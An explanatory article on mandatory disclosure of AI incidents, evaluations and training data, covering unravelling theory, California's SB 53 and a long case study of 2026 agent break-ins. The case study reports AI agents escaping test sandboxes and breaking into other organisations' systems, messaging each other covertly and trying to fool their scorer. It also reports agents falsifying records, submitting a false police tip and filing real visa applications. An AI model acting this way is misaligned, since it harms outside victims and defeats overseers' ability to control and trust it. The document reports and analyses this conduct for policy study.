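# Mandatory disclosure of AI incidents, capability evaluations and training data

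## Information flows, voluntary disclosure and mandates

Mandatory disclosure is regulation that requires companies to provide information about their products or conduct, and leaves it largely to others to act on it. Food labels and audited company accounts are long-standing examples. Governments have recently begun to require disclosure from artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which know far more than anyone outside about what their systems can do, what material went into them and how they have gone wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted requirements to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed such laws.

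The new rules cover three kinds of information: incidents, capability evaluations and training data. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or seriously departed from what its makers intended. Wei and Heim also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They place near misses late in a sequence that begins with a hazard (a flaw in the system) and continues with a situation (the flaw meets the outside world). Each law has its own, narrower definition of an incident, so a company may have to report an event under one law but not another.

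A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. Developers usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Training data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Companies that describe it publicly summarize its kinds and sources rather than publish the data itself.

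A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to give specified information to a specified recipient by a deadline, with a penalty for noncompliance. Under voluntary reporting, a company chooses whether, what, when and how to publish.

### Meadows and the meter in the hall

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows's essay *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System* (1999) is a well-known account of why changing the flow of information might change behaviour. It ranks the effectiveness of twelve ways to change a system, which could be anything from a fishery to a national economy. Taxes, subsidies and standards rank last, in a class she calls constants, parameters and numbers. The structure of information flows, meaning who does and does not have access to information, ranks sixth, just below the rules of the system.

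Her example is a group of identical houses, some with the electricity meter in the basement and others with it in the front hall, where residents could watch it turn faster as they used more power. Prices were the same for everyone, but households with the meter in the hall used about 30 per cent less electricity.

A tax on electricity would have changed a number in an existing loop, in which people use power, receive a bill and react to it. The meter in the hall created a new loop by showing people their consumption while they could still do something about it. Meadows thought that nearly all political effort goes into adjusting numbers, and that the adjustments seldom change how a system behaves unless they are large enough to trigger something higher on the list. She regarded missing feedback as a common cause of malfunction, and often a cheap one to repair.

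The story is thin evidence, since Meadows tells it as something she had heard, and her ranking rests on a practitioner's judgement. Economists have since studied another of her examples, the US Toxics Release Inventory, more rigorously. Still, the story clearly illustrates an information-flow intervention, which changes who receives which information without itself ordering or banning the conduct the information is about. A disclosure mandate combines two categories on her list, because it is a rule that requires an information flow, and it needs enforcing like any other rule.

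The houses also had an advantage that most AI disclosure lacks, because the person who saw the meter paid the bill and could turn off the lights. A report about an AI model usually goes to someone who cannot retrain the model, and it changes the company's conduct only if that person has some power over the company.

### Who receives the information, and what they can do with it

A company can report to a regulator in confidence, to other developers or to the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how developers build their models, including planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A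 developer would see its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that safety information and development details are sometimes hard to separate. For example, a technique for making a model behave well is both a safeguard and part of how the developer built the model.

The general public is not a recipient in that scheme. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, put more weight on publication. They found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms and remained opaque about how it acquires data, how it tests models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. They wanted policymakers, consumers and the public to have that information. Who receives a report matters because each recipient can use it differently.

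Regulators can act on disclosed information most directly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a government's national security experts, who could propose further tests or controls after learning that a model has new biological capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues add that, even without a new AI law, existing agencies may be able to deal with many of the problems that incident reports reveal. But an agency must be able to keep the information secret, understand it and act on it. Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need considerable time and talent to build such an agency.

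Buyers can switch suppliers or insist on better terms if the information lets them compare suppliers. Investors can value a company lower. Insurers with data on enough incidents can charge careless companies higher premiums, which those companies pay every year whether or not anything goes wrong. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data.

A published statement records what a company knew, or said it knew, on a given date. Someone injured by the company's model can later use the statement against the company in court, and a false statement may be grounds for a separate case.

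A developer may revise its safety policy after reading about a risk that a rival found, and Kolt and colleagues also expect scrutiny to push less cautious companies towards the practices of more careful ones. Disclosure could also make companies less cautious, since those that learn a competitor's model has a dangerous ability also learn that the ability is within reach.

Disclosure can also work through the company's own managers, because the company has to measure a thing before reporting it, and the managers see the measurement first. This route is the closest to Meadows's houses, since the people who receive the information also control what is being measured. It could work even if no outsider ever read the report.

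Most of these claims are predictions. Kolt and colleagues describe what reporting "could" do, and they rely on arguments and comparisons with aviation, finance and healthcare rather than measured effects on AI developers.

The routes can also interfere with each other. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and distinguished between two purposes, learning from what went wrong and holding someone responsible for it. Few systems serve both purposes, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. One solution is to run a separate system for each purpose, and another is a safe harbour, a rule that limits how others may use a report against whoever made it.

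Voluntary reporting can work very well when reporters have little to fear. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, and most of those reports are voluntary. Pilots generally aren't blamed for these collisions, but a company could be blamed if it reported that its own model had attacked someone's network.

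### Why a company might disclose without a law

Economists have a serious argument, known as unravelling, that good companies will publish even without a mandate and so force the others to follow. Two 1981 papers set it out, and both assume that sellers may withhold information but not lie.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller puts no label on a box, a buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the seller writes "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with the label, and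 the seller, expecting this, states the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He proves that when the buyer adopts what he calls "extreme skepticism", the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the process with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. In the example, only students with averages of 3.8 or higher disclose them at first.

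1. Everyone else has an average of 2.9, so an employer treats a silent student as a 2.9.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now do better by disclosing, and they disclose.
3. The silent students that remain average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose as well.
4. The same step repeats until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by speaking.

Applied to AI developers instead of students, the same argument becomes a case against disclosure mandates. The developer with the best safety results publishes them, the next best follows to avoid being grouped with the rest, and buyers can treat any missing result as a bad one. Grossman asked what a duty to disclose adds to a law against lying, and found that under his assumptions it adds nothing. The argument also holds for a monopolist with a new product, so it doesn't depend on competition.

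However, the argument depends on buyers being able to check what a seller states at almost no cost. Grossman accepts that much information can't be checked this way. He suggests that a seller who cannot prove that a car is well made can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can infer from a refusal that the car is poorly made. The promise works only if both sides can see the breakdown, and incident reporting would provide roughly that visibility for AI. The seller must also be able to afford the payment, which no seller could after a catastrophe.

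Milgrom points to a further condition of his model, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders cannot verify such a statement from an AI company.

### Untested or hiding

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. His answer was that managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Investors therefore cannot be sure that a silent manager is hiding bad news, which allows managers who do have bad news to withhold it.

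A worked example shows how much shelter there is. Let companies' safety results fall evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and let a share p of companies have run no test. Tested companies publish any result above a threshold t and keep quiet about anything lower. The silent companies are then a mixture. The untested make up a share p of all companies, with an average quality of 1/2. Those hiding a result make up a share (1 − p)t, with an average of t/2. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they value every silent company at the average of the mixture:

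[p · 1/2 + (1 − p)t · t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t]

A company whose result is exactly at the threshold t gets t if it publishes and this average if it does not, and the two must be equal. This gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, whose positive solution is t = √p/(1 + √p). Smith proves more generally that there is exactly one such threshold, that it lies below the overall average, and that it rises with p.

If a quarter of companies are untested, p = 0.25 and t = 1/3. Out of 100 companies, 25 have no result, 25 have a result below 1/3 and hide it, and 50 publish. Buyers value all 50 silent companies at 1/3, which overvalues those hiding a result, whose true average is 1/6, and undervalues the untested, whose true average is 1/2.

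| Share of companies untested (p) | Tested companies hide results below (t) | Share of all companies silent | Share of all companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 9% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 21% |

A few untested companies make it possible for many others to conceal their results. In this model, when one company in a hundred is untested, nine others can stay silent too. Buyers know that nine of every ten silent companies are hiding something, but they cannot tell which one is untested. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, for a given threshold, the more likely a company is to have information, the more its silence points to concealment. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, find in a broader class of models that full truth-telling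 stops being an equilibrium once the audience is unsure what the sender knows.

Unravelling can also fail for other reasons, which do not apply equally to the three kinds of AI information. One reason is the cost of disclosure. If publishing costs a company an amount c on the same scale from 0 to 1, Smith's equation for costly disclosure gives a threshold of 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth silent even when everybody knows that they have results. The cost may come from what rivals learn. Smith thinks this is the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information, and gives the example of firms that black out parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Training data looks like such a case, because a developer can hardly claim not to know what it trained on, but may well not want competitors or copyright holders to know.

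Companies may also stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. Everyone prefers more apples to fewer, but audiences can disagree about whether a test result is good. A test showing that a model is very good at finding security holes may please a customer who wants to fix them and alarm a regulator, so a company facing both has no single best result to disclose.

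Selective disclosure is a problem even when companies publish a great deal. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of a larger number of results, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. A sceptical buyer assumes that every omitted result is no better than the worst one shown, but never learns what it was. Readers of system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages, are in much the same position when the developer chooses the tests.

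Companies also disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith attributes this to factors the models leave out, such as fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for candour. In 2026, for example, AI developers published accounts of their own agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

### The gap between publishing and looking

In Dye's model, companies with bad results can stay silent because buyers may take them for untested companies. If every company had to run the test, and buyers knew it, p would be zero and the original argument would hold. Buyers would then infer that a silent company had a bad result, even without a duty to publish.

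The reverse arrangement, a duty to publish without a duty to test, does much less. In the example with p = 0.25, if every tested company obeys, the 25 companies still silent are the untested ones. Buyers who know this value them at 1/2, up from 1/3. A company that suspects its result would be poor therefore has a stronger reason than before not to test. Buyers may anticipate this and value silent companies lower, so 1/2 is an upper limit, but the law still discourages testing.

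*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a sender who first chooses whether to pay for evidence and then whether to pay to certify it. In one worked case, the sender gathers evidence only if the price of information, κ, is at most 1 and the cost of certification, γ, is between κ/4 and 1/2 − κ/4. Information has to be fairly cheap, and certification has to be cheap but not too cheap. Outside that range, the sender gathers no evidence, so a disclosure rule has nothing to reveal.

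Incident reporting has the same gap. A company that does not monitor its models after release will have few incidents to report, so its record will look better than that of a competitor that monitors them closely. A reporting duty that begins when a company "knows" of an incident can therefore favor companies that monitor less.

Mandates differ in how far they close the gap, and five questions bring out the differences.

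- What triggers the duty? It may be actual harm, a near miss, the release of a model or a date in the calendar, and some triggers depend on the company having looked.
- Who receives the information? A confidential report can be franker and more detailed, but it leaves buyers, insurers and courts with nothing to act on.
- By when? A report that arrives within days can help to contain an incident, while one that arrives a year later is mainly of use for learning.
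- Who checks it? Both unravelling and mandates rest on statements being true and complete, and companies have reasons to leave things out.
- What happens on failure? A penalty smaller than the cost of disclosing turns the duty back into a choice.

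## The 2026 agent break-ins: incidents disclosed without a duty to disclose

In 2026 several AI developers discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Most of the break-ins happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. In most cases the developers could choose whether to publish anything. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in US law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days, and every state requires notice to people whose personal data leaks. Neither rule clearly reaches an agent that enters someone else's system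 and takes no personal data. California's new incident law covers a narrow class of events tied to death, injury or catastrophic risk.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had got into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement and did not know which model the attacker was using.

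The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a hacking test in what the company thought was an isolated environment. They got out and looked for material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, they were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed it on July 21.

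OpenAI was therefore late to notice the attack, though it disclosed it quickly once it had. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cited people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI missed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on July 19, but the post gave no dates, so readers could not tell that the attack was over by the time of that alert.

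More detail came out under pressure. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page follow-up in late July with the seven bullet points OpenAI added to its post, and described demands from security researchers and executives for a fuller account. The August technical report gave much more detail, some of which reflected badly on OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages. On June 27, an alert led staff to the same behaviour, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating. A legal form requiring only a date and a short description would probably not have revealed all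 of this.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

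The two documents give different reasons for the break-ins. OpenAI described agents trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and that many were already confident their task was impossible. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers would not deter an agent that is after the scoring method. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit.

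METR and OpenAI negotiated that remit. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. They agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed in earlier work. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, but METR kept the right to describe its terms of access and to state whether the cuts hid anything important. METR reported that no cuts did so apart from those noted in the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

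OpenAI at first gave METR about 285 transcripts, or records of an agent's actions and written reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and brought the total to about 1,300. METR estimated that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

Some uncertainty came from the evidence itself. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler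 ones. The team also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The agreed scope excluded larger questions. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its response was adequate. The scope also excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. A regulator would probably have examined several of these issues first.

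Investigators who need a company's invitation have to consider how their reports will affect future invitations. METR wrote that it knew a report like this could discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions.

Terms also vary by company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, later signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks to investigate Claude's break-ins, with an option to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

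### When it happened, when the company knew, when it told anyone

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes between the date an incident happens, the date the developer detects it, and the date the people affected hear about it. The table applies this distinction to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told by developer | Public |
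|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By September 10 | September 10 | By September 24 |
| First three Claude break-ins | By July, one of them in June | Late July | By September | July 30 |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | By September | September |
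| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |
| Claude's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

The Australian case drew the sharpest political reaction. OpenAI's agent entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency in charge, on September 10, 84 days after the event. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, had published advice about the Hugging Face attack. This was five weeks after the agent entered the Medicare portal and seven weeks before OpenAI notified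 Services Australia.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, also reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra as well as at OpenAI.

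The Philadelphia case has the clearest dates. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a small Claude model was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and homicide detectives never received it. Police heard about it from Anthropic 81 days later and called the delay unacceptable.

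Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days to notice the tip and nine to report it. It would have met a two-week deadline that started at discovery, and the police would still have waited 81 days. A deadline that started at the event would have given Anthropic more reason to monitor closely, but a company cannot report an incident it has not found. The 84 days in the Medicare portal case could likewise reflect poor monitoring or slow reporting, depending on when OpenAI found the access.

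Hoefer recounts that the visa applications began as another practice exercise, in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a mock copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The department said that it had processed none of the 20 applications and that nobody had compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

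Anthropic published both cases on October 9 without naming the organisations involved. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) attributed this to requests for anonymity from some of them. The names still became public. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried the police department's statement before Anthropic's report appeared, and a State Department official confirmed the visa applications. The White House then said reporting was "not optional", but did not name a penalty.

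### Companies that searched, and what they found

Voluntary disclosure prompted a rival to search its own records, as defenders of voluntary disclosure would have hoped. PBS reported that Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's incident. Nine days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

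Anthropic had used an AI tool to search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case of similar or worse severity. The false tip and the visa applications came to light in late September, and Anthropic rated them as less severe.

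Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three in July to four in early September, and rose again in October. The total depended on how widely it searched and how severe an incident had to be to count. A developer that had not searched would have had no incidents on record at any point. Anthropic discovered that it had missed the fourth break-in while preparing for an outside investigation that had not yet begun.

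Meta made a disclosure after OpenAI and Anthropic did, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), two outside testing organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported further attempts to compromise other people's systems, some of which succeeded.

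Rivals also used each other's reports. Anthropic built new tests that recreate parts of its own incidents and of the attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI research model. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious Claude break-in, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These tests are better evidence for disclosure than most of the reforms that followed the break-ins, because Anthropic could not have tested its models against OpenAI's incident without OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI shut down the research model, and Anthropic tightened its monitoring and its requirements for testing partners, but both companies would have had reason to make these changes even if they had kept the incidents secret.

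Disclosing quickly made Anthropic's first account less accurate. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. In September, after weeks of experiments, it withdrew that explanation for the worst case. It now thought Claude had read the evidence selectively so that it could continue the task, and it regretted taking the model's stated beliefs at face value. Anthropic published this correction voluntarily, and a less careful company could have left the milder explanation uncorrected.

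Companies can also leave questions unanswered. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask for a second time whether anyone at the company or its testing partner Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic's reply to the first letter had not addressed the question. In the same letter, the office used OpenAI's technical report as a standard for judging Anthropic's disclosure.

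### Nineteen of what?

OpenAI later published a series of shorter case reports. In October, Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the count doesn't show how many occurred. To calculate a rate, a reader would need to know how many agent runs OpenAI had searched, what it had searched for and which cases it had judged too minor to include. OpenAI's July updates had already hinted at such minor cases by mentioning "a few accounts" that models had accessed in other evaluations, without naming the services.

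The UK AI Security Institute's count also happened to be 19, but it covered single actions by two companies' models in the institute's own tests, whereas OpenAI's covered cases involving its own agents, so it makes no sense to add or compare the two figures. Anthropic used a third method, sorting its October cases into four categories of behaviour. METR had meanwhile documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and was asking companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst.

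Public databases are meant to bring these reports together. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare case as incident 1707, dated June 18, and draws on five reports. June 18 is when the event happened, so a later reader could easily assume that people knew about it in June. Another entry, on the break-ins that outside testers found, draws on four sources, including a Reuters story and the database's copy of the UK institute's own report. The database is useful for finding and comparing public accounts, but its editors compile entries from published material and have no access to a company's logs, so it cannot include an incident that nobody has published.

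The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), one of its entries, describes a laboratory study in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. According to an AI-generated summary, no real-world harm occurred. The entry belongs in the monitor because it covers hazards, but a rising total could mean more harm, more research or more press coverage.

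Developers also have a private channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company may tell its peers more than it would tell the public, and its peers are well placed to use the information. But victims outside the group, such as Hugging Face or a police department, get no information under the agreement, and outsiders cannot see what members have shared or withheld.

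Plaintiffs can also use a candid report in court. ABC News reported that an advocacy group had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company that publishes voluntarily can respond to a lawsuit by publishing less, although OpenAI was still adding cases to its series in mid-October.

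## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws: the duty to report incidents

California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same definition. But a California official told legislators in August that the attack fell below the threshold, so OpenAI had no duty under the act to report it.

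### Who must report, and what they must say

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones face a fine if they don't.

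Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

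A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

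A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery.

The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief plain description and whether it was connected with the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

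Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* offers members of the public the same confidential portal for reporting incidents that it offers developers. This would let a victim such as Hugging Face alert the state before the developer had worked out what happened. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

California's public-records law does not apply to developers' reports. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. Buyers, insurers and rival developers therefore cannot use the reports or the summary to compare companies. If the state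 receives very few reports, the summary may have to be vague to keep companies anonymous.

Large developers must also send the office, in confidence, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This could give the state some warning about models that the public has never used, but it depends on the quality of the company's own assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it less thoroughly.

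The act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. In court, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

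The narrow definition of an incident weakens this protection. A company that doesn't report an event outside the definition hasn't broken the reporting rule, so an employee who reveals the omission needs another ground for protection, such as a catastrophic danger or the state's general whistleblower law.

### The Hugging Face attack under the four definitions

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four definitions clearly support that answer, but whether the fourth does is debatable.

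The first definition doesn't cover the attack because nobody was injured. Even if a thief copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report it under this definition unless someone was hurt. For this kind of incident, the act's whistleblower chapter also counts property damage, but the reporting duty doesn't.

The second definition covers this kind of conduct, because the agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped their developer's control. But the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

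The events also don't meet the third definition, loss of control, because they caused no injury. The act doesn't define loss of control, but it would be hard to describe the events as anything else, because the agents left the environment that OpenAI had built to contain them and attacked another company.

The fourth definition is the only one that requires no actual harm. It has several parts, and an incident must satisfy all of them.

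The first part is deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this could be argued either way, because the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The case for deception grew stronger in August, when METR reported that the agents had sent each other unsanctioned messages, hoped to fool the automatic scorer and falsified some records. But the falsified entries it found were minor, and a lawyer could still argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitoring system. Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR and OpenAI published these details.

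The exception for tests in SB 53 covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation measured hacking skill inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company, and their reading fits the text better than KQED's.

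The last part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena note that better hacking ability makes an AI agent potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in AI models. They add that this attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the act requires the behaviour to demonstrate a greater risk, not to cause the harm. About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company that nobody had told them to attack, and what they did fits two of the three kinds of conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have justified either reporting the attack under this heading or not reporting it.

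The fourth definition concerns deception of the developer, so it may fit what happened inside OpenAI better than it fits the attack. On June 27, OpenAI staff responded to an alert about agents leaving each other messages, and on July 5 they found that agents had taken over an internal service. If either event qualified, the 15 days would have ended on July 12, during the attack, or on July 20, the day before OpenAI's announcement. At the time of these events, it would have been even less clear whether catastrophic risk had increased, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

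The act did not cover the other break-ins of 2026 either. Mission Local lists those at Anthropic and Meta, and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because an absence of reports could mean that nothing qualified, that nobody looked or that somebody broke the law. OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED, but SB 53 did not require it to.

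### New York and Illinois: faster reports of the same incidents

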